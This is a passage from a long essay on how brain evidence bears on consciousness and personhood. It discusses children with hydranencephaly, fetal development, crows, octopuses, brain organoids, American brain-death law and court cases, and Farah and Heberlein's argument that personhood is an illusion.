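Doctors deciding whether to continue treatment also look at scans of the damage to the brain. A scan can help them judge whether a patient has the capacity for consciousness, but it can't show that she is conscious now. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) also distinguish a system's capacity for experience from its current state. Someone under propofol has the same anatomy as she had an hour earlier, when she was talking. The donor's preserved brain still has its synapses in place, but it is inactive.

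Intact anatomy shows, at most, that a brain could support experience if it were working properly. Missing anatomy could be more decisive. If a scan shows that a patient has lost a structure necessary for consciousness, she can't be conscious, whatever her EEG looks like. But a doctor has to know which structures are necessary to draw that conclusion, and researchers still disagree about whether the largest, the cerebral cortex, is one of them.

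### Brainstem, thalamus and cortex

Neurologists usually separate arousal (being awake) from awareness (having experiences). *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* (Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues, 2024) describes four familiar combinations of the two.

| State | Arousal | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waking life | Yes | Yes |
| Dreaming | No | Yes |
| Vegetative state | Yes | No |
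| Coma | No | No |

The "no" for the vegetative state is a diagnosis that can be wrong, since some of these patients pass the command tests.

Arousal depends on the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating small groups of cells there activated the whole cortex. Damage to the same areas could leave an animal drowsy or comatose. Until then, many scientists had assumed that the cortex controlled its own sleep and waking.

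The thalamus, which lies above the brainstem near the middle of the brain, relays signals from the senses to the cortex and helps cortical areas communicate. The cortex sends many fibers back, and on the standard view awareness depends on the resulting loops. Damage to one part of the cortex can take away color vision or the ability to recognize faces but leave the person otherwise conscious.

No single area of cortex seems to be necessary for consciousness. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anesthetic while talking to his patients. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, recounts that Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed 750 such operations and were struck by how much cortex a patient could lose without any break in consciousness. People who lose a whole hemisphere also remain conscious.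 But these patients all still had plenty of cortex, and adults with massive damage to it on both sides usually enter a vegetative state.

The cerebellum, at the back of the head below the cortex, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and people can live without it. In 2015 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had no cerebellum. She hadn't spoken clearly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven, and she was still unsteady, but she was plainly conscious. Other parts of her brain may have compensated during childhood, but adults who lose much of the cerebellum to a stroke or a tumor also stay conscious, although they become clumsy and may slur their speech.

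The usual explanation is the wiring. The cerebellum has a vast number of similar small circuits that work in parallel and exchange few signals, whereas areas of the cortex constantly influence one another. Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure of a physical system, originally excluded the cerebellum for this kind of reason. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* found that activity in the cerebellum varies somewhat with the level of consciousness, but a region's activity can change when someone falls asleep without that region being needed for experience. A large number of neurons, real or simulated, is therefore poor evidence of a capacity for consciousness.

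### Children born with little or no cortex

In anencephaly, as doctors usually define it, most of the skull and the cerebral hemispheres fail to form. Nearly all these babies die before birth or within days of it, so there is little time to observe them. In hydranencephaly, the hemispheres begin to develop, but something, usually a loss of blood supply, destroys most of their tissue during pregnancy. Fluid fills the space left inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem survives, and the baby may seem healthy for several months.

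In 1994, an American task force cited hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state. In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), Shewmon and colleagues described four children with little or no cortex and judged them all to be conscious. The children could tell familiar people from strangers, preferred certain music and responded to pain. Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?* reports that one was fascinated by his reflection, though it isn't clear whether he recognized himself. Shewmon's group suggested that the brainstem and nearby structures had adapted to take over some functions of the missing cortex.

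Merker thinks no such adaptation is needed. On his account, a system in the upper brainstem combines what an animal perceives, what it needs and what it could do next, and this is the basic function of consciousness. He thinks the cortex makes experience richer, but the brainstem alone can sustain a simple form of it. Merker read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for parents of children with hydranencephaly, then spent a week with five of the families. He saw children smile, cry, and grow more and more excited as a familiar adult played with them. He reports that some children kick hanging trinkets to make a noise.

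The children also have absence seizures, short epileptic spells in which they stare and stop responding. Parents notice when the child "is back". Merker counts this as weighty evidence that the children are conscious, presumably because a child can't lose consciousness she never had. But the parents observe a loss of responsiveness, and a skeptic can accept that the child was responsive before the seizure without accepting that she was having experiences.

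Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, gathered more systematic evidence by surveying 108 caregivers. Of those who answered each question, 81% said that the child was aware of her surroundings, 88% that she recognized certain voices and 96% that she felt pain. They didn't say yes to every question, as only 26% said that the child reached for objects, and 9% had seen her touch or turn toward a part of her body that hurt. But the participants were volunteers from support groups, and most judged pain by crying, which a skeptic could call a reflex.

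Some of the 357 people with hydranencephaly in Aleman and Merker's records lived for decades, and the oldest was 35. This contradicts the common belief that people with the condition die young, which *Methodological issues in consciousness research* repeats in describing them as unable to move and short-lived. However, the records probably overstate typical survival, because parents whose babies die in the first few days may never join a support group.

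One objection is that most of these children have some cortex. Ing and colleagues trace the injury to a blockage of the carotid arteries, which supply the front and sides of the brain. Other arteries supply the back, so some of the occipital cortex, which handles vision, usually survives, often with scraps of other lobes. A PET scan of one 16-year-old showed the remnants taking up glucose, as working tissue does. Ing and colleagues argue that such remnants may be enough to support consciousness in a young brain that can reorganize itself.

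Merker had anticipated the objection, arguing that the surviving tissue may be scarred or cut off from the thalamus, and that its location does not match what the children can do. Visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, yet the children usually hear well and see badly. In the survey, 93% of caregivers said that the child could hear, but only 31% gave an unqualified yes for sight.

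This is good evidence that the children can respond to sounds without auditory cortex, but weaker evidence that the remnants of cortex contribute nothing to experience. Merker points out that the loss of blood can damage the optic nerve, so a child might see badly even if her visual cortex worked. Her experience of a sound, if she has one, might also depend on surviving cortex outside the auditory area.

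In a case from 1926, the neurologist Eduard Gamper studied a girl who had no nervous tissue above the thalamus and whose thalamus did not function. She could smile, and remnants of cortex can't explain this because she had none. But sleeping newborns smile too, so a smile alone is weak evidence of experience.

Other critics accept the behavior but doubt that it reveals experience. Coenen (2007) replied that the brainstem is crucial for being awake, while experience seems to require the thalamus and cortex. Ward (2007) called Merker's behavioral signs vague and warned that they lead to contradictory judgments about who is conscious. Blindsight strengthens their case. Some adults with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, apparently guided by visual centers in the midbrain that give them no visual experience they can report. Still, these adults' brains developed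 with a visual cortex, and verbal report also depends on the cortex.

*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes looking for a difference like that between REM and non-REM sleep, since people often dream in REM sleep. Finding one would be interesting but not decisive, because brainstem circuits can produce much of REM sleep without the cortex.

Both sides agree that the brainstem is necessary for consciousness, at least in an ordinary human brain, but disagree about whether it is sufficient. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls the brainstem hypothesis "a distinctly minority view" but adds that current evidence doesn't rule it out. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* gives the hypothesis much less credence and treats the need for a cortex in humans as the well-supported consensus.

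Doctors can reject a diagnosis based only on a scan without settling the theory. Schiff (2005) describes vegetative patients as showing no evidence of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. A child who calms for her mother and screams at strangers shows some evidence of awareness, though it isn't conclusive. Other children may not show any. McAbee (2000) describes a child with hydranencephaly who, at five and a half, showed no definite awareness of the environment. Doctors therefore need to examine each child, and it would be reckless to withhold pain relief because a scan shows no cortex.

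If Merker is right, the effect of losing the cortex also depends on when it happens. An adult's brainstem has come to rely on signals from the cortex over years, and sudden damage cuts them off. In hydranencephaly, the brainstem develops largely without those signals. The same missing cortex on a scan could therefore indicate unconsciousness in an adult but not in a child with hydranencephaly.

### Before birth

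A fetus has a cortex, but it is unfinished. Fibers from the thalamus first gather in the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. They begin to enter the cortex itself at about 23 or 24 weeks of pregnancy and keep making connections for many weeks. Researchers have learned something about the neural activity that follows by studying slices of fetal tissue and EEGs of premature babies.

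| Weeks | What researchers have found |
|---|---|
| 23 | No spikes detected from neurons in slices of fetal cortex |
| 24 onward | Bursts of activity separated by quiet periods in the EEGs of preterm babies |
| 26 | Neurons in the deeper layers of cortical slices spike and receive signals |
| 31–34 | Waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep begin to have distinct EEG patterns |
| 37 onward | An additional slow-wave pattern begins to appear in non-REM sleep |
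| 40 | Regular periods of wakefulness, organized around feeding |

The tissue findings come from a study summarized in *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, and the sleep findings from *Emergence of mature cortical activity in wakefulness and sleep*. The EEG changes gradually, with no particular week when an adult pattern suddenly appears. According to *EEG-based deep learning estimates preterm infants' cerebral age*, activity shifts from scattered bursts to a more sustained pattern because connections between the thalamus and cortex, and within the cortex, are maturing.

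People who think experience requires a connected cortex usually say it can't begin before about 24 weeks of gestation. Some also want signs that the connections are working. In a 2005 review of fetal pain, Susan Lee and colleagues judged that fetuses probably can't feel pain before 29 or 30 weeks. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that pain was unlikely before 28 weeks.

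In *Reconsidering Fetal Pain* (2020), Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann defended a much earlier date. They questioned whether pain needs a cortex and pointed to working connections between the thalamus and the subplate. In their view, a fetus might feel immediate pain, without being able to reflect on it, from as early as 12 weeks. Derbyshire had previously argued that a fetus cannot feel pain, and the two disagree about the morality of abortion.

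Their argument weakens the case for treating 24 weeks as a firm boundary, but early connections don't show that a fetus feels anything. *When does consciousness arise?* places the basis of feeling below the cortex. It argues that the necessary structures are functional by the third trimester and that pain relief for fetuses and newborns is therefore an ethical imperative. This argument relies partly on evidence from the children with hydranencephaly, so it is open to the same objections as Merker's theory.

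Others think consciousness begins later. In 2005 David Mellor and colleagues argued that low oxygen and sedating chemicals in the womb keep the fetus asleep until birth. If they are right, a preterm baby may be a poor guide to a fetus of the same age. Even preterm babies spend very little time awake, sometimes only 2%. In *Consciousness in the Cradle* (2023), Tim Bayne, Joel Frohlich and colleagues wrote that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and might begin before birth. If consciousness requires a baby to represent her own mental states, as some theories hold, it may not begin until after her first birthday.

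Estimates of when feeling begins range from 12 weeks of pregnancy to more than a year after birth, although they are based on much the same anatomy. They differ mostly because people disagree about whether feeling requires a cortex and whether it requires any self-awareness. Dating the arrival of the thalamic fibers more precisely wouldn't settle either question, and using such a date to say when a person begins would also require a moral argument.

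### Birds and octopuses

Crows solve new problems and remember where they have hidden food, though birds have no six-layered cortex like a mammal's. Much of the bird forebrain consists of clusters of cells, and anatomists long thought it was a primitive structure that could support little more than instinct. In a 2020 study, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two crows to report whether they had seen a faint mark on a screen. In a part of the forebrain called the nidopallium caudolaterale, activity soon after the mark appeared varied mainly with its brightness. Later activity varied with what the crow went on to report, even when the marks were equally bright.

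Monkeys show a similar pattern in the cortex. A crow's report isn't a description of experience, and the later activity could reflect a decision without any feeling. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that an animal can't be conscious simply because it lacks a mammalian cortex, because a different arrangement of cells can support a function that researchers associate with conscious perception in mammals.

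Octopuses are a more distant case, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. About two-thirds of their roughly 500 million neurons are in their arms. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected acid into one arm of several octopuses. They tended the injured spot and later avoided the chamber where they had received the injection. They also came to prefer a chamber where a local anesthetic had given them relief. A simple withdrawal reflex wouldn't explain those choices, although some unconscious forms of learning might.

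In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch (2024) recommend that researchers use many such tests, including ones for planning, for weighing feelings against other information and for dreamlike states. In octopuses, the signs of dreamlike sleep include changing skin patterns. Studying animals lets researchers apply the same tests to many species, at different ages, and see which results occur together.

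A theory based on human anatomy can also be extended to insects. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's argument that the central complex, part of the insect brain, has the same function as the midbrain structures in Merker's theory. Both combine information from the senses into a model of the animal moving through its surroundings. Barron and Klein reason that if this function is enough for experience in a vertebrate, it should be enough in an insect. Their argument depends on Merker's claim about the midbrain. If a working cortex is necessary for experience in humans, the resemblance gives us little reason to think that a bee feels anything.

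### Brain organoids

A brain organoid is a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Its neurons are human, so in that respect it is closer to us than a crow is. For *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (2019), Trujillo, Gao and colleagues grew organoids that resembled developing cortex and recorded their electrical activity every week for about ten months.

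At two months, the organoids produced a burst of activity about every 20 seconds. From four months, the bursts had a second peak, and by six months they contained waves at two or three cycles a second. The timing then became less regular. Drugs that interfered with the neurons' chemical signals could stop the bursts or remove the waves within them, so the activity depended on communication between cells.

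The bursts reminded the team of the EEGs of preterm babies, and they tested the resemblance in four steps.

1. They took 101 recordings from 39 preterm babies, which Stevenson, Oberdorfer and colleagues (2017), in *Functional maturation in preterm infants measured by serial recording of cortical activity*, had used to estimate the maturity of a baby's brain.
2. They chose 12 of the 23 available measurements, mostly of the timing and length of bursts. The skull and scalp alter many other features of an EEG, and an organoid has neither.
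3. They trained a program to predict a baby's age from those measurements, without showing it any organoids.
4. They fixed the program's settings and gave it the organoid recordings.

The program did badly with organoids younger than 25 weeks. For older organoids, its average prediction rose roughly in line with their true age in culture, although individual predictions varied a lot. The team found no such significant trend in mouse neurons, in a flat layer of human neurons, or in cultured cells from human fetal brains.

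The match was partial. Organoids and babies had similar numbers of bursts per hour, and the number rose with age in both, but the typical length of a burst followed different trends. Also, a program trained only on babies will assign a baby's age to any recording. An organoid assigned an age of 30 weeks has a pattern of bursts similar to that of a baby that age, but it may differ from the baby in every other way.

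Trujillo and colleagues did not infer consciousness from the match. They declined to claim that an organoid works like a baby's or an adult's whole cortex, and noted that their organoids were about a million times smaller than a human brain. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the organoids were conscious, because researchers disagree about whether preterm babies have experiences at the age when they produce these bursts.

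Since then, the debate has turned to what else an organoid would need to be conscious. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), James Croxford and Tim Bayne argue that an organoid with no sensory input or motor output isn't a plausible candidate, because consciousness depends on having a body and on representing something. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch would take the possibility seriously if an organoid had a working brainstem, or an artificial substitute, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles.

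Newer tissue models give this disagreement practical importance. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford joined four organoids into a chain that ran from sensory neurons through spinal cord and thalamus to cortex. Stimulating the sensory end with a chemical caused activity to spread along the chain. The chain had a kind of sensory input, but no body to protect and no brainstem to produce wakefulness. Bayne and colleagues list organoids among the systems that still lack a validated test for consciousness.

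The same burst of neural activity is better evidence of a capacity for consciousness in a preterm baby than in an organoid, although it isn't proof in either. The baby has a brainstem and a body, and she is at a known stage of a process that usually produces a child who can talk about her experiences. An organoid has human genes and some of the same cell types, but no organoid has grown into anything that could tell us whether it had been conscious. A crow's brain is unlike ours, but the crow has a body to look after and uses what it sees to decide what to do. Doctors can treat an intact cortex as good evidence of capacity in an adult because so many other people with the same structures, developed in the same way, have been conscious. Without that shared biology and development, the same anatomy would be much weaker evidence.

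## From signs of consciousness to personhood

A patient with a PCI of 0.45 is very probably conscious. Most people think mice are conscious too, but being conscious doesn't make a mouse a person. A more detailed recording of the patient's brain wouldn't establish personhood either. To infer personhood from brain activity, an examiner also needs a premise about what makes something a person, which has to come from moral philosophy or law.

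### The bridging premise

Written out in full, the simplest argument goes like this:

1. The patient's brain shows a certain feature, such as a PCI above 0.31.
2. In beings like her, that feature is a reliable sign of consciousness.
3. So she is probably conscious.
4. Any conscious being is a person.
5. So she is probably a person.

Doctors establish step 1 by measuring, and researchers support step 2 with validation studies. Step 4, the bridging premise, concerns the standing that a conscious being deserves, so no recording can support it.

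Step 4 is also too broad, because it would count mice as persons. A follower of Locke would instead say that a conscious being is a person if it can reason and can think of itself as the same thing at different times. That is much more plausible, but steps 1 to 3 would no longer lead to the conclusion, because a PCI score isn't evidence of a self-concept. Suppose the examiner is 95% sure that the patient is conscious, and thinks that a conscious patient with these injuries has a 60% chance of meeting the rest of Locke's definition. She should then be 57% sure that the patient is a person, and repeating the PCI test can improve only her estimate that the patient is conscious.

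Many people would instead start from the premise that every living human being is a person, whatever her mental state. For them, brain evidence matters only if it helps show whether she is alive. Establishing moral status takes a weaker premise than establishing personhood. If any being that can suffer matters for its own sake, good evidence of consciousness brings the examiner much closer to establishing moral status, although PCI doesn't measure suffering either.

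Evidence about consciousness can rule out personhood more easily than it can establish it. On Warren's view, doctors could conclude that a patient was no longer a person by showing that her unconsciousness was permanent, without testing her reasoning. This helps explain why brain evidence has influenced law and medicine mostly at the end of life.

### The flat EEG of 1968

By the 1960s, ventilators could keep oxygen and blood moving through patients whose brains no longer worked. Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) proposed that doctors declare such patients dead. The committee behind it, led by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher, gave two reasons. Keeping the patients going was a heavy burden on families and hospitals, and the old criteria for death could cause controversy over organ transplants. The committee listed four signs:

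- no response to anything, including intense pain
- no movement during an hour of observation, and no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes
- no reflexes, with wide pupils that don't react to bright light
- a flat EEG

The first three signs were enough for a diagnosis. The committee wanted doctors to confirm it with an EEG when they could, but a hospital without the equipment could rely on the bedside signs.

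The EEG recording was to last at least ten minutes, preferably twenty, and show no reaction to noise or a pinch. At high sensitivity, an EEG machine also picks up the heartbeat and interference from the room. The committee therefore suggested recording the heart on one channel and placing a second pair of electrodes on the back of the patient's hand, where they would pick up the interference but not brain activity. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and drugs such as barbiturates, since a cold or drugged brain can show no electrical activity and later recover.

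With those precautions, a flat EEG is good evidence that the cortex has stopped working, but it doesn't explain why a patient whose brain has stopped working is dead. The committee called an organ that can never function again "for all practical purposes dead", but that is equally true of a kidney, and people survive the loss of their kidneys. Robert Truog, a Harvard ethicist, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the committee was confident it could identify patients who would never wake up, but that the step from there to death isn't entirely intuitive.

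An Arkansas court had already refused to take it, in a case that the committee discussed. Hugh Smith died at the scene of a car crash in 1957, and his wife Lucy died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that they had died together, because both had "lost their power to will at the same instant". In 1958 the court replied that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead", replacing the petitioner's bridging premise about minds with one about bodies.

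### All functions of the entire brain

Most American states now follow the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980). Under the Act, people are dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if they have suffered "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must follow accepted medical standards, but the Act doesn't specify any tests, including EEG. Its introductory note expressly rejects "neocortical death" and the persistent vegetative state as grounds for declaring death.

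American medical societies have since stopped recommending EEG even as a supporting test for brain death. Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists the recommendations that the American Academy of Neurology and three other societies issued jointly in October 2023. Doctors diagnose brain death by examining the patient and checking that she doesn't breathe as carbon dioxide builds up in her blood. If her injuries make part of the examination impossible, they can test whether blood still reaches her brain, but they should not use an EEG instead.

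*Ancillary tests for brain death* explains that an EEG assesses the cortex, so it can be flat while deeper structures or the brainstem still work. Sedatives, cold and electrical noise can also distort the EEG. Electrical silence is technically defined as no activity above 2 microvolts for at least 30 minutes, between scalp electrodes at least 10 centimeters apart. A patient can meet this strict definition and still have a working brainstem.

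The opposite case, in which a patient meets the bedside criteria but has had some EEG activity, has been disputed in court. In 2015 Nevada's supreme court considered the case of Aden Hailu, a student whose hospital said she was brain-dead although earlier EEGs had shown activity. The court doubted that the guidelines her doctors had followed could establish the loss of all brain functions, which Nevada's law required. Two years later the legislature wrote the guidelines into the law.

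A similar mismatch concerns the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that controls the release of several hormones. In many patients who meet every bedside criterion for brain death, it still helps regulate the balance of salt and water. The 2023 guideline allows doctors to declare these patients dead anyway. Critics reply that this regulation is a brain function, so not all of the brain's functions have ceased.

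One answer is that only some functions count. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* says that state laws modeled on the Act are meant to measure the loss of all brain function that the body needs to work as an integrated whole. But control of water balance seems a fairly good example of such a function. Defenders can also point to the phrase "accepted medical standards" in the Act, but the drafters' note lets doctors choose only the tests, not what the tests have to show. The critics' reading fits the Act's wording better. Still, a working hypothalamus is no evidence that the patient feels anything, so the dispute is about whether her body is alive.

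The Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023), a draft revision, offered two options. The first kept the old wording. The second required permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes, which is roughly what doctors test, so the hypothalamus would no longer have mattered. A loss is permanent if the function won't return, perhaps because nobody will try to restore it, and irreversible only if nothing could restore it. The drafters couldn't agree, and in September 2023 the commission paused the project and left the original wording in place.

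### Whole-brain, brainstem and higher-brain standards

The American Act uses a whole-brain standard. Britain uses a brainstem standard, under which a patient is dead when brainstem damage has ended her capacity for both consciousness and breathing. Some philosophers prefer a higher-brain standard, which no country has adopted. On their view, a person dies when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, even if her body still breathes without help.

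| Standard | What must be gone | Can EEG activity remain? | A permanently vegetative patient is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain | All functions of the entire brain | Not if "all functions" is taken literally | Alive |
| Brainstem | Consciousness and breathing, through loss of the brainstem | Yes | Alive |
| Higher-brain | The capacity for consciousness | Yes, if it no longer supports experience | Dead |

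The whole-brain and brainstem standards give the same result for most patients, because swelling that destroys the upper brain usually destroys the brainstem too. The results can differ when the injury starts in the brainstem. A hemorrhage there may end breathing, reflexes and every outward sign of awareness while the cortex still has a blood supply and produces an EEG. To avoid declaring such a patient dead, doctors following the 2023 guideline should confirm on a scan that the upper brain has also suffered catastrophic damage.

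Both standards are usually defended as ways of telling when a human organism has died. *The End of a Human Organism as a Self-Moving Whole* builds on a 2008 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which held that a living thing must do the "fundamental work" of keeping itself going. On this view, a body that has lost consciousness and makes no effort to breathe has stopped doing that work. In *Are Brain Dead Individuals Dead?*, Brugger (2016) sees reasonable doubt about whether brain-dead people have died, because some of their bodies still appear to organize themselves as wholes. Pregnancy is a difficult case for the Council's view because a brain-dead woman's body, with a ventilator and intensive care, can sometimes sustain a fetus for weeks.

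In *An Alternative to Brain Death*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan disputes the assumption behind this argument that we are organisms and that our deaths must therefore be the deaths of organisms. He holds that each of us is an embodied mind, so a person can cease to exist while her organism lives on. This is close to Locke's distinction between the person and the human animal.

The higher-brain standard has the best philosophical case as an account of when a person ceases to exist. It would also be the most dangerous to apply, because doctors cannot reliably show that a breathing patient has permanently lost consciousness. A law that treated a vegetative diagnosis as death could count as dead some patients who pass tests of whether they can follow commands.

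The law can also disregard the brain altogether. NEJM Clinician notes that every American state has a brain-death statute, but that New Jersey is the only one where doctors may have a legal duty to continue organ support. New Jersey doesn't let doctors declare death by brain criteria if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until 2018, even though the move had not changed her brain.

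### Does a person begin when the brain does?

If a human being dies when her brain stops working, she may begin when it starts. In *The brain-life theory*, Goldenring (1985) proposed that medicine define a human being by the presence of an active human brain. A human life would then run from the onset of "brain life", eight weeks into gestation, to brain death. Other writers have placed the beginning at the first formation of the cortex or the first detectable EEG from it. Gareth Jones, a neuroanatomist, examined the idea in 1989 under the name "brain birth", and in a later paper he listed proposed dates from 25 days to 36 weeks.

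The dates differ because people disagree about which function matters. At eight weeks, the fibers from the thalamus won't enter the cortex for almost four months, so Goldenring's date can't mark the beginning of experience on any theory that requires a cortex connected to the thalamus. Dates based on a recording also depend on the equipment. A more sensitive instrument than an EEG would give an earlier date for cortical activity, and one that could pick out mature activity would give a later date.

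In *The Search for the New Pineal Gland* (1992), Mario Moussa and Thomas Shannon objected that the search for brain life repeated Descartes's mistake of expecting a biological marker to reveal a person. Descartes had identified the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain, as the seat of the soul. An anatomist can say when a structure appears, but she needs a further premise to conclude that a person appears with it.

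Someone can accept brain death without accepting brain life. Downie (1990), in *Brain Death and Brain Life*, argues that if brain death is death because an adult organism can't function as a whole without a brain, the same reasoning doesn't support brain life. An early embryo has no brain, yet its cells divide, specialize and grow in a coordinated way, so an organism doesn't need a brain at the start of life as it does in adulthood. *Determining life from death* makes the related point that the right criteria for death vary with how developed the organism is.

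Downie allows that the symmetry would hold if death were the loss of consciousness, but she considers that definition indefensible. Defenders of the higher-brain standard would disagree. They could accept a symmetrical beginning, but they would place it when the fetus or baby first became capable of experience, probably long after eight weeks.

Death also requires that the lost function will not return, which is why the Harvard committee wanted a second set of tests a day later. A doctor who examined a healthy fetus twice, a few weeks apart, would expect to find more function the second time. A flat EEG could come from either a brain that will never work again or one that has not started working yet. Under the 2023 guideline, doctors may not diagnose brain death in a baby who has not reached the equivalent of 37 weeks of gestation.

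This difference doesn't show when a person begins. People who agree about every EEG and scan could still disagree about that, because some think a fetus's future already gives it full moral standing and others think it doesn't have that standing until it is self-aware.

### A baby without a cortex

If personhood depended on cortical anatomy, a baby with anencephaly would be one of the clearest examples of a living human being who is not a person. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992) concerned such a baby, a girl with a working brainstem but no cerebral hemispheres. Her parents learned of the condition during the pregnancy and chose a caesarean birth in the hope that her organs could save other children. Because the organs are usually unfit for transplant by the time such a baby's brainstem fails, the parents asked for her to be declared dead while she was still breathing.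 Her doctors refused because they feared civil or criminal liability.

Trial judge Estella Moriarty turned the parents down because part of the baby's brain still functioned. "Death is fact, not an opinion," she said (Los Angeles Times, *When the State Makes a Family Tragedy Worse*). The baby died nine days after birth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Life Ruling for Baby With Brain Defect Upheld* (1992), but the state's supreme court still took the case because the issue was likely to arise again.

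The justices reached the same result for a different reason. Florida's brain-death statute applied only to patients whose breathing and circulation depended on machines, and this baby had been breathing unaided. For everyone else, the court adopted the traditional standard, under which death is the irreversible end of breathing and circulation. By that standard, the baby was not dead while her heart was still beating.

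The Supreme Court of Florida reported a medical task force's conclusion that babies with anencephaly are permanently unconscious because they have no cortex. The court did not reject this finding, though it noted that nobody had ruled out suffering beyond all doubt. But it would change the common law only for a public necessity or to protect a fundamental right, and it found no consensus that either was at stake.

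The evidence for a public necessity was mixed. Between 30% and 50% of children under two who needed a transplant died waiting for one, but the task force found only 12 successful transplants from babies with anencephaly. Some commentators also feared that calling these babies dead would make them "nonpersons", and that other people who lack cognition would later be treated the same way.

So the law protected the baby from having her organs removed, even though the main medical evidence before the court described her as permanently unconscious. The decision doesn't show that she was a person in the moral sense. The justices declined to say who was right about the ethics, and on Warren's criteria a baby who could never be conscious would not be a person. The task force's conclusion is also open to challenge, because the task force assumed that consciousness requires a cortex, which Merker disputes.

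### Do brains detect persons or invent them?

Farah and Heberlein (2007) argue in *Personhood and Neuroscience* that there may be no boundary between persons and non-persons, although the disputes about fetuses, vegetative patients and babies with anencephaly all assume there is one. Philosophers have proposed similar lists of traits for personhood for centuries, but nobody has found a principled way to say how much of each trait is enough. Joseph Fletcher, for example, suggested that a human being with an IQ below 40 might not be a person and that one with an IQ below 20 definitely isn't, but he could just as well have chosen other cut-offs.

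Farah and Heberlein think that replacing psychological traits with brain systems as criteria for personhood leaves the same problem. A woman who loses her visual cortex is obviously still a person. It is less clear whether she would still be one if she lost all her language. If she instead lost one neuron at a time from the areas that support reasoning and self-awareness, her abilities would fade gradually, and no single neuron's loss would turn her from a person into a nonperson.

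They then argue that people feel so sure the world divides into persons and things because the brain has a network for perceiving people. Parts of it respond to faces and bodies, and others to purposeful movement or to thoughts about someone's mental state. In one experiment, volunteers in a scanner played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random. A region at the front of the brain was more active when they believed their opponent was human. In another, the network responded to simple shapes that seemed to chase each other or dance, but not to shapes that moved like billiard balls.

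Part of the brain's network for recognizing people seems to be present from birth, since babies less than 30 minutes old follow face-like patterns with their eyes more than other patterns. The network is hard to suppress. People playing an economic game were more generous when the computer screen displayed a pair of cartoon eyes. Farah and Heberlein compare personhood to a visual illusion that persists after someone has explained it. Because the brain uses one system for people and another for everything else, a difference of degree feels like a difference in kind. They conclude that there is no fact of the matter about whether a given being is a person, and they would rather ask about its capacities and interests.

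Reason's *Are Persons Just an Illusion?* describes several of the 15 commentaries the journal published. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked whether there are also no mountains, vegetables or weeds, since nobody can define those precisely either. In their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2007), Farah and Heberlein answered that people at least agree on how to rank things in an ordinary vague category. For example, they agree that a lamp is less clearly furniture than a sofa but more clearly furniture than a doorknob. People don't agree on how to rank a vegetative patient, a fetus and an ape as persons. This answers Churchland well, but the disagreement might only reflect different moral views.

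Two other commentators, Buford and Allhoff, pointed out that an innate tendency to see persons doesn't prove that persons don't exist. Farah and Heberlein accepted the logic but called the argument silly. If there is a projector in a theater and no sign that the film's stars are in town, they said, nobody should suspect that the figures on the screen are the actors in person. But the comparison assumes that the projector accounts for everything the audience sees. When people talk to other human adults, they repeatedly find reasoning and self-awareness that the person network doesn't create. Farah and Heberlein themselves say that some things clearly have minds much like ours.

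Another philosopher, Adina Roskies, suggested that persons are real and that the automatic system sometimes misidentifies them. Her view fits the experiments better. Cartoon eyes can trigger the system by mistake because real eyes usually belong to a person. Mark Sagoff added that the idea of equal respect for every human being is historically recent, so a system that people have had since prehistory can't fully explain it.

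James Nelson defended the concept of personhood by pointing to its clear cases, such as ordinary adults. Farah and Heberlein replied that if "person" covers only those cases, it is just a new name for a normal adult human. But the word would still be useful for an upload, which might have all the mental traits of a normal adult without being human.

The experiments also show why an examiner's own reaction to an upload isn't evidence about the upload. If the dead woman's upload appeared on a screen with her face and voice, it would activate the examiner's person network at once. The same program running without a display probably wouldn't.

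### Which traits brain measures can support

Brain measures can support Locke's and Warren's criteria to very different degrees, even in a human patient for whom researchers have validated the tests.

| Criterion | What brain measures can contribute | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness (Locke and Warren) | PCI or a command test, with anatomy as evidence of capacity | Little more, if the test is valid for this kind of being |
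| Feeling pain (Warren) | Only the evidence of consciousness | Reports of pain, or choices that reflexes can't explain |
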